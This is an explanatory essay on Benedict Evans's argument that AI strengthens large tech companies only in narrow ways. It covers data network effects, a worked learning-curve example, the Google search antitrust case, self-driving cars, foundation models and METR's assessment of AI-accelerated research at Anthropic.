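# Benedict Evans on whether AI makes strong tech companies stronger

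## What did Evans argue in 2018?

In December 2018 the technology analyst Benedict Evans published a short essay, *Does AI make strong tech companies stronger?*, about who would gain from machine learning. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. It needs a great many examples, and Google, Facebook and Amazon already had vast stores of them, so many people concluded that these companies would pull further ahead. Evans thought they would, but only in "fairly narrow ways". He argued that data is useful for little beyond the task it comes from, and that machine learning would become part of everybody's products, as databases had.

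Evans began his career in 1999 as a junior bank analyst working on technology share offerings. He later held strategy jobs at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's profile, *Benedict Evans*. In February 2014 he joined Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm. He said then that he would keep analysing the industry in public while helping the firm find and support companies.

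That gave him an interest in the answer. A venture firm buys stakes in startups, and a startup that relies on machine learning is a bad investment if Google's data guarantees that Google will win. Everlaw and Drishti, the two startups he discussed in the essay, were both Andreessen Horowitz investments, as he disclosed. The firm had led Everlaw's first large funding round and taken a seat on its board, as a16z (2016) announced. Everlaw's chief executive then appeared on the firm's podcast in *The Product Edge in Machine Learning Startups*, where Shankar, Harris and Sinofsky (2017) told founders that they could compete with big companies on fairly small data sets if they built the right product. But the firm could also benefit if data advantages were strong, because its startups might build them. In an earlier episode, *Data Network Effects*, Rampell, Pande and Chokshi (2016) had discussed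 how startups could build the kind of data advantage that Evans later played down.

### The feedback loop

Evans explained machine learning using the example of recognising cats in photographs. Engineers used to write rules for finding edges, fur, legs, eyes and pointed ears, then combine them and hope they worked. He compared this to building a mechanical horse, which is possible in theory but too complicated in practice, because nobody can spell out all the steps by which people walk or recognise an animal. With machine learning, the engineer supplies 100,000 pictures labelled "cat" and 100,000 labelled "no cat", and a statistical engine finds what separates the two sets. The resulting model can sort new pictures, but it contains only the patterns in those sets. In *Notes on AI Bias*, published in April 2019, Evans noted that image recognisers tend to label a grassy hill "sheep" because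 most photographs of sheep have a lot of grass in them.

"For now, (much) more data is almost always better," Evans wrote in the December essay, and the worry follows from this. A company with more data trains a more accurate model, which makes its product better. The better product attracts more users, who supply more data by using it. As the cycle repeats, a rival that began with less data falls further behind.

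This loop is a special case of a network effect, which exists when a product, such as the telephone, becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In a data network effect, more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. People searching on Google don't benefit directly from other people using it, but everyone's clicks help Google rank the results. The venture investor Matt Turck argued in *The Power of Data Network Effects* that a company with such a loop becomes ever more entrenched, "as nobody can serve users as well".

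An economy of scale is a fall in cost per unit as output grows, which favours large firms even without a network effect. Barwise (2018) pointed out in *Why tech markets are winner-take-all* that digital products have marked economies of scale because they cost a lot to create and almost nothing to copy. Economies of scale and network effects can each help to produce a winner-takes-all market, in which a lead reinforces itself until one or two firms hold nearly all of the market.

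Evans had drawn the distinction in an August 2017 essay, *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars*. He thought makers of laser sensors would have economies of scale, but no carmaker would have to buy a particular sensor just because other carmakers had. He expected maps to have network effects, because each self-driving car surveys the road as it drives. A company that had sold 500,000 cars would have fresher maps than one that had sold 10,000, and every car it sold would improve all the others. Evans therefore accepted that data network effects exist, but he questioned how common and how strong they were.

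A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot copy by spending money and effort. A commodity is a product whose suppliers are interchangeable to the buyer, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of supply. In *The Dynamics of Network Effects*, Evans's colleagues Coolican and Jin (2018) give the example of ride-hailing apps, whose passengers hardly care which driver turns up.

By 2018 investors had watched one internet market after another go to a single company. In *Winner Takes Most*, a post on his blog AVC, Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures listed Google in search, Amazon in e-commerce, Facebook in social networking and Uber in ride-sharing among them. Pick (2015) reported on the post in *Fred Wilson* in October of that year. Wilson attributed the pattern to network effects and to the ability of a service with more users and more data to do more for its customers. He wrote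 about the internet in general and did not mention machine learning, and he hoped that open data or the blockchain might one day break the pattern.

*The Economist* argued in a May 2017 leader, *The world’s most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data*, that machine learning extracts more value from data, that data brings "extra network effects", and that vast pools of it can act as "protective moats". A month later Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the venture firm Sinovation Ventures, extended the argument from companies to countries. Lee wrote in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* that AI was an industry in which "strength begets strength", and added that a company with more data also attracts the people who can improve its product. He expected most of the money to go to the United States and China. In September 2018 he told WBUR (2018), a Boston radio station, that data was the new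 oil and that China would be "the new Saudi Arabia". Evans had such slogans in mind when he complained of people who thought that Google, or China, had "all the data".

### The argument of the December essay

Evans saw "some truth" in the worry that AI would make strong tech companies stronger, but he argued against it, starting with the openness of the science. Machine learning developed in universities, so researchers published nearly everything as soon as they had it, and anyone could read the papers and build on them.

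This step is weaker than it looks, because a paper is only useful to people who can apply it. Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, warned companies that same month of a "war for AI talent" in which most would struggle to hire. *AI Transformation Playbook* (Ng, 2018) suggested retraining existing staff instead. Evans had one good anecdote to support his view, which he told in a June 2018 essay, *Ways to think about machine learning*. Three engineers at Instacart, a grocery delivery company in which Andreessen Horowitz had also invested, used free tools from Google to build a system that improved the routes of the company's shoppers through shops by 50%.

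Evans argued that if methods are open, data is what's scarce. The rest of his argument depends on the claim that data is specific to a problem. More handwriting samples improve a handwriting recogniser, for example, but not a system that monitors gas turbines. General Electric has turbine readings, Google has searches and American Express has records of card fraud. Turbine readings cannot teach a system to spot a fraudulent payment, and web searches cannot show that a turbine is about to fail.

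Evans argued that machine-learning applications are as narrow as their data. A washing machine can't wash dishes or cook a meal, a chess program can't do anybody's taxes, and a machine-learning system that translates text can't recognise cats. He had already used the washing machine in June to argue against the idea that Google or Microsoft had built one general-purpose intelligence. In the 1950s, he wrote, people imagined humanoid robots doing the housework, but they got washing machines. Evans treated this narrowness as provisional, calling the specificity of data and applications "a moving target" because researchers were trying to make learning transfer from one data set to another. He used the same phrase for the amount of data a model needs. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can do many different tasks, later made the premise of narrow applications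 false.

From these two claims he concluded that many different companies would use machine learning, each on its own data. Google "will have all of the Google data" and better search results, he wrote, but this would only make it "better at being Google." General Electric would monitor its engines better, and Vodafone would plan its network better.

Evans concedes a lot in that line. If Google gets better at being Google, then a strong company does become stronger in search, through the loop that people feared. Ng used search as his example of the loop and judged it "hard for competitors to break into", and Evans did not contradict him in the December essay. Evans disputed that the advantage would spread from search to everything else. Ng held a similar view on that point. He advised ordinary companies to become leaders in AI within their own industries rather than compete with Google in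 AI generally, and he had seen chief executives buy whole companies for data that turned out to be useless.

Evans considered the objection that every industry will then get its own Google, with General Electric or Vodafone protected from competitors by its turbine readings or call records, but he gave no general answer. He wrote that it depends on who owns the data, how unusual it is and where it makes sense to pool it. An industrial company might train its own models, pay a contractor to do so, or buy a finished product that a vendor has trained on other people's data. Some data is unique to one business, some is useful to many companies, and in some cases the vendor soon has all the data it needs.

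Everlaw's software for legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when one side may send the other huge numbers of documents, could mix these cases. It could pick out the anxious emails among a million without any training on the case in hand, because examples of anxious writing can come from anywhere. It could also group emails by subject using only the client's own documents, which would not have to be shared. Evans's example at the opposite extreme was a manufacturer of very large vehicles that was using machine learning to build a better flat-tyre detector. The detector, which Evans called "a feature, not a moat", needed many examples of flat tyres, but these are easy to get.

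Stories like these show that such cases exist, but not how many markets resemble the flat tyre and how many resemble search. Evans did not try to count, so he gave only a loose overall estimate, that there "may be as much decentralization as centralization".

### Machine learning as the new SQL

Evans's favourite comparison for AI was SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, which he set out most fully in June. Before relational databases appeared in the late 1970s, a company generally needed a custom engineering project to list all customers who had bought a certain product and lived in a certain city. Relational databases made such queries routine. They led to Oracle, which sold the databases, and to SAP, which built business software on top of them. SAP and its peers in turn made possible the global just-in-time supply chains behind Apple and Starbucks. Evans wrote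 that nobody dismissed Salesforce on the grounds that "Oracle has all the database".

Evans argued that databases had economies of scale but only limited network effects. Safeway's database, for example, does not get better when Caterpillar buys the same one. "Much the same actually applies to machine learning," he wrote, because Caterpillar's data would not help Safeway either.

Between June and December he qualified this. In the later essay he accepted that some problems are common to many companies, that a vendor can pool several customers' data to solve them, and that "there are network effects in data here". For example, each client's recordings could improve a call-centre anger detector for the other clients. A database vendor has no comparable data to pool. An empty database is also ready to use, while a machine-learning company that starts without data has what Turck called a "cold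 start problem". Evans listed finding the first data among the basic questions for any machine-learning startup. The comparison with databases works for machine learning as a whole, which no vendor was likely to own, but less well for particular products.

Evans ended the December essay by discussing what happens once every company has machine learning. Part of Walmart's success came from using databases to manage its stock and logistics better than other retailers. Today, using databases wouldn't set a new retailer apart, but a retailer without them would fall behind. "SQL became part of everything and then disappeared," Evans wrote, and he expected the same of machine learning. He predicted that there would soon be no "AI" startups, only legal software companies and factory analysis companies that used it. Walmart's history also shows that an early, skilful user can gain a great deal before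 competitors catch up. In June, Evans had guessed that machine learning would start to get boring in ten to fifteen years.

In 2018 Evans described something close to a commodity, though he did not use the word in either essay. He had used it in June 2016, when he wrote in *AI, Apple and Google* that machine-learning techniques were "not necessarily commodities, yet", and he used it again in April 2019, when he wrote that databases had become "a commodity that was part of everything".

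Evans also doesn't discuss the cost of computing in the December essay. He knew that computing power could be an advantage. In his essay on cars, he had observed that being part of Google helped Waymo, its self-driving car company, which reported 25,000 real miles of autonomous driving a week and a billion simulated miles in 2016. But the typical project he had in mind in 2018 was a wrinkle detector for car seats, running on a cheap chip with a smartphone camera sensor. The price of computing hardly mattered for projects of that size, so he didn't need to mention it when arguing about who could afford to build them.

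### "There is no such thing as 'data'"

Evans kept to this position for the next few years. His favourite example in *The deployment phase of machine learning* (Evans, 2019) was a manufacturer that had put a camera "on a stick" over its production line to catch one type of defect. "Google doesn't have that data, and neither does China," he wrote, and one of the big outsourcing consultancies had built the system. The essay also described a role for the tech giants that he had barely mentioned in 2018. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had added basic capabilities such as speech recognition to their cloud services, and startups now rented them. Descript, which lets people edit recorded speech as if it were text, did not need to build its own speech recogniser, and Amazon was "never going to build Descript". This helped newcomers, as Evans said, but it also let the strongest companies earn money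 from everybody else's machine learning, regardless of who held the data. He did not ask how much of that money they would keep.

Evans made the argument most bluntly in May 2022, in *There's no such thing as data*, which also ran in the *Financial Times*. By then he had left Andreessen Horowitz after six years and was an independent analyst in London and a venture partner at another investment firm, according to the biography published with Mosaic Ventures' copy of the article. He now argued that "data" is countless separate collections of information that are not interchangeable. Siemens has readings from wind turbines and Transport for London has ticket swipes, but the turbine readings are no use for planning a bus route. Having both would not help Google or Tencent build a better image recogniser. The Chinese delivery company Meituan can use its 50 million restaurant orders a day to plan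 routes, but not to guide a missile, and perhaps not even to deliver restaurant meals in London. Evans therefore thought that the claim that China has more data than America invites the question "more of what data?", just as nobody asks whether America has more SQL.

He also argued against the idea that people should own their personal data. A single "like" on Instagram means little by itself. Its value lies in who else liked the same picture and what else they liked, across a billion people, and a user who left for TikTok could not take that information with them. Evans was making a point about data ownership, but it also means incumbents have an advantage over newcomers, who can neither buy nor copy the activity of a billion people.

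In 2018 Evans twice noted that research might change how much data a model needs and how far learning carries over from one data set to another. In 2022 he left out both cautions and said flatly that nobody can add data of every kind "to one giant pool and get more and more insight".

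## Does more data keep making a product better?

The feedback loop that worried people in 2018 depends on more data continuing to make a product noticeably better. If the improvement stops, a company can go on collecting data without getting further ahead. In the December essay, Evans asked how a new machine-learning company gets its first data and how much it needs. A modest amount may be enough, but then competitors can probably get it too. If the product needs a lot of data that is hard to get, the next question is whether the product improves indefinitely as data is added or follows an S curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off.

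Evans wrote that "it depends," and he distinguished three cases. When data is unique to one business, competitors may never get it. General Electric's engine readings might be useless for analysing a Rolls-Royce engine, and General Electric wouldn't share them even if they were useful. Other data, such as call-centre recordings, is useful to many firms, and the vendor that pools it has the network effect that Evans conceded. When a product already works, the vendor hardly needs the next customer's data.

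A product can move from one case to another. For example, a vendor that pools calls has a network effect only while its software is still improving. Once the software is about as good as it will get, the early lead matters only if customers have already settled on one vendor. The maker of the flat-tyre detector has no lasting protection because any competitor can collect the examples.

### A worked example

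Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes errors 10% of the time after training on one million examples, and that its error rate is proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.3. With *n* million examples, the error rate is 10% × *n*^(−0.3), so ten times the data roughly halves it.

| Leader's examples | Leader's error | Error of a rival with a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
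| 1 million | 10% | 20% |
| 10 million | 5% | 10% |
| 100 million | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 1.3% | 2.5% |

More data always helps on this curve, but each example helps less. Going from one million to ten million examples removes five percentage points of error. Removing the next 2.5 points takes another 90 million examples. The rival always makes twice as many errors as the leader, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to little more than one.

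Whether that gap keeps the rival from winning customers depends on how much each mistake costs the customer. Suppose both companies charge about $1,000 to check 10,000 documents, and the leader has a billion examples. The leader makes about 126 mistakes and the rival about 251. If each mistake costs the customer a cent, the leader's extra accuracy is worth $1.25, so the rival can win the job with a slightly larger discount. If each mistake costs $100, the extra accuracy is worth $12,500, so the rival could not win the job even if it charged nothing.

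Real products may also reach an error rate that more data can't reduce, in which case the rival eventually catches up. But rare cases that barely affect the average can matter a lot to customers, and a company with little data may have seen none of them.

### Learning from everyone or from one customer

It also matters whose data improves the product, and for whom. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) modelled competition between firms that learn from their customers in two ways. In across-user learning, a firm pools customers' data, and what it learns from some improves the product for others. In within-user learning, what a firm learns from one customer's repeated use improves the product only for that customer. Their Oxera article, *Is knowledge power?*, gives the Nest thermostat as an example of a device that adapts to its owner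 with use.

Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) explains that only across-user learning can create a data network effect. If a thermostat learns only from its own household, it doesn't improve when a million other people buy one. But a family that has used it for two years would have to start again with another brand, which gives them a reason to stay. The maker keeps existing customers more easily but gains no advantage with new ones, because its thermostat has no more data on a new household than a competitor's does. A chatbot that remembers its user's earlier conversations discourages switching in the same way.

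In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright complained that people equate learning from data with ordinary network effects, which leads to "exaggerated claims of competitive advantage and lock-in". They distinguished learning from data from the network effects of services such as Tripadvisor and Stack Overflow, where users value what other users have written. Those effects can be powerful even if the company learns nothing from its data. In a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, they said that the belief in an unbeatable edge from customer data "is usually wrong".

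A model cannot establish how common such cases are, so it cannot justify the word "usually". In their own model, the size of the advantage varies with the shape of the learning curve, the data firms have already accumulated and what customers believe. Showing how strong the loop is therefore requires evidence from particular markets.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

Amazon is one of the companies that supposedly had "all the data", and it has to forecast demand for an enormous range of products. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) used Amazon's internal retail sales data to measure how forecasts improve as data grows. Bajari, the lead author, was Amazon's chief economist at the time, so the study had access that outsiders lack, but Amazon also had an interest in the result.

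They separated two ways a retailer can gain data: selling more products, and selling each product for longer, which builds up a longer history. Statistical theory suggested diminishing returns to both, with an error proportional to 1/√*N* + 1/√*T*, where *N* is the number of products and *T* the number of time periods. Quadrupling the length of the history should therefore halve the part of the error that depends on it. The forecasts improved with longer histories, but the effect of adding products was "essentially flat".

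This supports Evans's claim that data is specific to its task, even within one company and one kind of forecast. Data on garden hose sales apparently did little to help Amazon predict headphone sales. A long sales history does give an established retailer an advantage, but a newcomer builds one by staying in business, and the added benefit shrinks as the history grows. The study did not vary the number of customers, so it doesn't test the whole loop. Amazon might also gain from its data in other ways, such as recommending products.

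### Google search

Search is the strongest case for the loop. People type such varied queries into a search engine that more data keeps improving it, and Evans wrote in 2017 that this improvement "does seem indefinite". The best evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany it.

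Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that 13 months of Google's user data equalled more than 17 years of Microsoft's Bing's. The government's economic expert, Michael Whinston, analysed 3.7 million distinct query phrases from the two search engines. About 93% appeared only on Google, and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing therefore lacked clicks mainly on unusual queries, and may have had plenty on common ones.

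In his September 2025 opinion on remedies, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Mehta added revenue to the familiar feedback loop. With better results, Google attracts more users and earns more from each one. More users also attract more advertisers, who bring in more revenue. Google can then invest that revenue and use it to pay the companies that send it traffic, which brings in still more users.

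Much of this loop depends on money rather than data. Google broke the law through exclusive distribution agreements, not by collecting clicks, and those agreements also brought it queries that might have gone elsewhere. The findings are good evidence that data helped Google stay ahead, but they don't show how large its lead would have been without the agreements.

Mehta nevertheless thought the data important enough to make Google share some of it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment that December, explains that Google must give qualified competitors information about its search index and some user data, and supply them with search results and text advertisements. A competitor qualifies if it meets data security standards, poses no risk to national security and has a plan to compete, and it must recertify every year.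 Mehta did not require Google to share advertising data, because the government had not shown that this would increase competition. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) adds that he refused to order a possible later sale of Android.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, criticised the court for narrowing the government's data-sharing proposals so much that they might not work. It noted that Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its closest rival's.

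Sharing Google's click data with rival search engines could show how much that data matters. A court can order this, whereas it can't give a new telephone company another company's callers. If rivals improve quickly once they have the data, it was a large part of what they lacked; otherwise, Google's lead rests more on its engineering, brand or agreements.

Nobody had run that test by May 2026. Google appealed in January and asked to pause the data sharing (Berg, 2026, *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*). Mehta refused for now because sharing was "still months away", and ordered the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access (MLex, 2026).

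Both sides have appealed. In July the government challenged the decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the appeal was still undecided at the start of that month.

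The case is consistent with Evans's view, since he expected Google to get better at being Google. But his phrase "fairly narrow ways" seems too mild, because one of those ways covers nearly all of web search. Evans had also written that Google's strength in search did not make it good at anything else. Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, however, extended the remedies to generative AI products because chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, and he feared that Google would carry its dominance over to them. But Google could do that through its distribution as well as its data.

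### Self-driving cars

Evans expected driving to differ from search. In his August 2017 essay, he identified two network effects, one in maps and one in driving data. Machine learning can use records of how people behave on the road to predict what other drivers will do, and every car a company sells can send back more records. These records also make the company's simulations more realistic. Recognising cyclists does not require a fleet, because a company can get enough pictures of them in other ways.

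Evans then asked when more data would stop making a self-driving system much better. He thought a car that could drive around Naples for a year without getting confused would have little room left to improve, so there should be a ceiling. The outcome would depend on how many companies could collect enough data to reach it. Smaller carmakers might pool their maps, which BlackBerry and Nokia could never have done with their users. If five or ten companies reached the ceiling, carmakers would buy self-driving systems much as they buy airbags. If only Waymo did, it could set its own terms, as Google had with Android.

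Tesla made the biggest bet on fleet data, expecting it to give the company "a crucial advantage", as Evans put it in a 2018 essay that the blogger Brandon Donnelly quotes. From late 2016, its cars with the Autopilot option had eight cameras and a forward-facing radar, but no lidar, the laser sensor that most other projects used to measure the shape of their surroundings. Nobody yet knew how to build an accurate enough picture of the road from cameras alone. Tesla was collecting data "that no-one today can read", Evans wrote in 2017, and betting that computer vision would become accurate enough before lidar became cheap.

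Waymo was the first to offer driverless taxis to the general public, in Phoenix in October 2020, using lidar, detailed maps and a fleet of hundreds of cars. The Chinese company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan in 2022. Tesla already had millions of cars on the road when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, but an employee still sat in the passenger seat. It began offering some rides without an employee on board in January 2026.

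The company with by far the most cars was therefore years behind one with a tiny fleet, which counts against the simple idea that the most data wins. But Waymo also had better sensors and the backing of Google's parent company, so the comparison isn't a clean test of data. Money mattered a great deal. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before it stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

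Being first also doesn't determine who will profit. In *Is Tesla disruptive?*, Evans pointed out that Apple pioneered personal computers, but Microsoft and Intel made most of the profits. If cameras alone prove good enough, Tesla could expand without fitting lidar to its cars, and its huge fleet would help it find rare situations that a small fleet seldom encounters. Those situations also make it hard to tell how close any company is to the point where more data stops helping, because a car that handles every ordinary street may still have a lot to learn from the one intersection in a million miles that confuses it.

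## What did foundation models do to the argument?

Evans wrote in December 2018 that with machine learning "each thing you build can only do one thing," and much of his argument rested on that premise. Amazon's forecasts, Google's rankings and Waymo's cars fit it, because each learns from data about its own task. But the premise failed with foundation models, which learn from text and images on almost every subject. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about a photograph.

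### One model, many tasks

The cat recogniser of 2018 needed people to label 200,000 pictures, and the labels were useful only for recognising cats. Developers of large language models, which are foundation models trained mainly on text, avoid most of that labour. They have the model predict the next word of a passage, compare its prediction with the real word, and adjust the model to make the real word slightly more probable, repeating this across an enormous collection of writing. Because the next word is already in the text, nobody has to label it or decide beforehand what the model is for.

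This one exercise produces many abilities because different passages require different knowledge. Predicting the French half of a bilingual document takes some ability to translate, and predicting the next move in a recorded chess game takes some grasp of chess. Developers add pictures by pairing them with their accompanying text. They then adapt the model by training it on examples of good answers, and users adapt it again each time they describe a task in a prompt.

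Evans (2022), in *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*, described generative models as pattern recognition run in reverse. A system that has found the pattern in pictures of cats can make a new picture that fits it, or combine it with another pattern to get "cats in space suits". Evans (2023), in *AI, and everything else*, contrasted the machine learning of 2013, which got a million pictures of cats, with that of 2023, which got "the entire written output of all human intelligence".

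A single model in 2026 can attempt all four of the tasks that Evans used as examples in 2018. It can translate, and it can also recognise cats, which he had said a translation system could not do. It can play chess, and it can consult a specialised chess program if the user lets it run other software. It can also work through a tax return, although somebody should check the result, because models can get such things wrong. In Mosaic Ventures' *Building AI products*, Evans recounts spending an hour on India's online visa application and then asking ChatGPT about the process. Most of the points in its answer were partly or completely wrong. The model was GPT-4o, which newer ones have long since overtaken, but even it could attempt a question about visas, unlike a washing machine, which cannot wash dishes at all.

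In May 2022, Evans said flatly that nobody could pool every kind of data and get more and more insight. Six months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and pooling text of every kind turned out to work extremely well.

Part of the old premise still holds, because private data remains specific to its source. A model trained on every public manual on gas turbines doesn't have the readings from one of General Electric's engines. But software no longer has to be as narrow as the data any one company holds.

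### Data that no incumbent owned

Foundation models were trained mostly on text that anyone could collect, rather than on private data held by Google, Facebook or Amazon. According to fs.blog's summary of a podcast interview, Evans called the incumbents' data advantage illusory because language models need vast amounts of general text, which is readily available, so data is effectively a commodity.

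OpenAI's early lead supports Evans. It started the boom without a search engine's clicks or a social network's likes, and Google and Meta spent 2023 rushing out models of their own. If private behavioural data had been decisive, those two companies should have been ahead of OpenAI.

Evans still concluded that data didn't help Google to win everywhere, but for almost the opposite reason. In 2018 he had argued that data was too specific, and now he argued that it was too general for anyone to own. The newer argument has better evidence behind it, but it holds only as long as models learn mostly from public text. If labs exhaust what they can learn from that text, private collections will matter more.

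Evans had also relied on the one-task premise to argue that Google's strength would stay within search. Once that premise failed, a company with the best general model might sell it to lawyers, programmers and hospitals without owning data from any of those fields. So people could again worry that AI would make strong tech companies stronger, this time because of the model itself.

### General technology, single-purpose products

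Evans answered this question mainly with an argument about products. In *Unbundling AI* (October 2023), he accepted that "one piece of software could become any tool". He compared language models with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. People could ask Alexa anything, but it could answer only 10, 20 or 50 kinds of question, because somebody at Amazon had to build each answer by hand, for example by writing a module for cricket scores. A language model could handle both the question and the answer.

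Evans doubted that this made a chatbot the right product for everything. Someone facing an empty text box has to think of something to ask, then keep rewording the request until the result is usable. He pointed out that a small business can manage its invoices in Excel with enough nested formulas, but it could also buy QuickBooks. He expected companies to turn useful prompts into buttons in the same way. Hundreds of startups were already doing so, and critics dismissed their products as "thin ChatGPT wrappers".

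In *Building AI products*, Evans used electric motors to make the same point. They are a general-purpose technology, but people buy them as part of a drill, a blender or a washing machine. WPP, the advertising group, had built a dashboard that let its staff steer models towards a brand's tone of voice or a target audience. It could suggest 50 ideas for selling a product, and its design made clear that it was not meant for unrelated questions, such as ones about appendicitis.

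Evans had used the washing machine in 2018 to show what software could do, but he was now using it to show what people would want to buy. That claim is weaker and less useful for predicting who will profit, because the owner of a general model can also build the single-purpose products.

Evans saw that the pattern might break. *Unbundling AI* left open the possibility of a few very large, expensive models that would "reach much further up the stack", doing work that specialised software did before. His December 2023 slides set out both outcomes. General-purpose AI might need lots of single-purpose tools around it, as earlier technologies had, or far fewer applications might automate far more jobs. Thousands of companies could share the gains in the first case, but most would go to whoever owned the models in the second. Evans leaned towards the first. He wrote of the second in *Building AI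 products* that he didn't think models could "really do that yet", which was a judgement about the models of the time and didn't rule out later ones doing it.

### Renting other people's experience

Language models might also weaken advantages that incumbents already have. In *Humans in the loop*, Evans had described Google and Facebook in 2019 as vast mechanical Turks, after the eighteenth-century chess automaton with a man hidden inside. Facebook can't really tell what a post is about, so it relies on its users' judgment by tracking who liked the post and what else those people liked.

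Evans (2025), in *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, asked whether a company still needs its own users to work out what else a customer might want. Amazon can see that people who buy packing tape often buy bubble wrap. A language model might infer that the customer is moving house and show an advertisement for home insurance or broadband, which Amazon's purchase records probably wouldn't suggest. Evans wrote that a new shop could rent this ability from a general model, through a software connection, without first attracting millions of shoppers.

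Evans immediately limited the claim. General knowledge about people who move house doesn't show that a particular customer is moving. The shop still has to track what each person does, and Amazon has years of purchase records. The model can therefore replace some of what a company learns from its users as a group, but not what it learns about each one.

Evans was also imagining what a model might do, and he offered no test of one against Amazon's own recommendations. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, agreed that models could erode the advantage of large behavioural data sets, but only if they can reason reliably, which Dubach doubted. Even if they can, Amazon can combine the same models with its purchase records, so a newcomer would start from a much better position than before but could still remain behind. Models might erode the data advantage more in web search, where Bing lacked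 clicks on unusual queries, because a model that can interpret a rare query relies less on what earlier searchers clicked.

### Withheld methods and copied models

Evans's 2018 argument began from the openness of the science, but the leading labs now keep many of their methods to themselves.

In 2018 Evans could treat data as the scarce resource because methods were free, but at the frontier methods are now scarce too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published unusually clear evidence of this in November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most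 informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is only one lab, but it evidently believes that rivals would gain from knowing how it works.

Capability still spreads, but more through finished models than through papers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and adapt them to a new job without knowing how the developer produced them. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a cheaper model to produce similar answers. This works even when the stronger model's owner publishes nothing, because the owner can hide its data and methods but has to show customers the answers it sells.

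These routes help followers keep up. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), Evans put China about six months behind the frontier and noted that its developers relied heavily on other people's work. A company can't take back a published paper, but it can stop releasing its parameters or cut off a customer it suspects of copying. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it is better for catching up than for overtaking, and it cannot be used on a model that a lab keeps in-house.

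### A lead that others could never match

In the same February essay, Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive frontier models, the most capable foundation models at the time, and they overtook one another every few weeks. His strongest claim about competition between the labs was that there was "no mechanic we know of" by which one company could get a lead that others could never match. Windows had such a mechanic, in which developers wrote for it because it had the users and users bought it because it had the software. By contrast, when a startup builds an application on a foundation model, its customers don't know or care whose model it is.

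He named some things that could change this, the most obvious being continuous learning. Developers currently train a model and then release it in a more or less fixed state, so one person's conversations don't improve another person's answers. A model that kept learning from all its users would get better as its audience grew, and the most popular one could improve fastest. That would be the kind of data network effect people feared in 2018, but across every subject.

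Another possible advantage was proprietary data, which Evans called "the dark matter of AI". Foundation models haven't been trained on the data in companies' SAP or Salesforce systems, or on the millions of spreadsheets inside investment banks. Labs can sometimes buy such data or pay people to create it, but Evans observed that all the other big players can too. That would give rich labs an advantage over poor ones, but no single lab would gain a lead that other rich labs couldn't match.

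Evans also considered usage data. OpenAI had the most, with 800 to 900 million weekly users, but he doubted that it was worth much because 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. That figure suggests that most users hadn't formed a strong habit, but it is weaker evidence that the data had little value. If 800 million people each sent one message a week, OpenAI would still receive more than 40 billion a year. The number of messages doesn't show whether a model could learn anything new from them.

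He refused to put memory on the list, calling it "stickiness, not a network effect". A chatbot that remembers one person's job and family gets no better for anyone else, like the thermostat that learns only from its own household. A new user therefore gains nothing from the chatbot's memories of the existing 800 million.

### Models that speed up research

A lab could also extend its lead without network effects, or even any users. If its best model helps its researchers build a better one, and that model helps them more, the lab may get further ahead of the rest. Evans's February list doesn't include this loop, although he allowed that "there might be something else" he hadn't thought of.

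METR's assessment is the best evidence that such a loop has started. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

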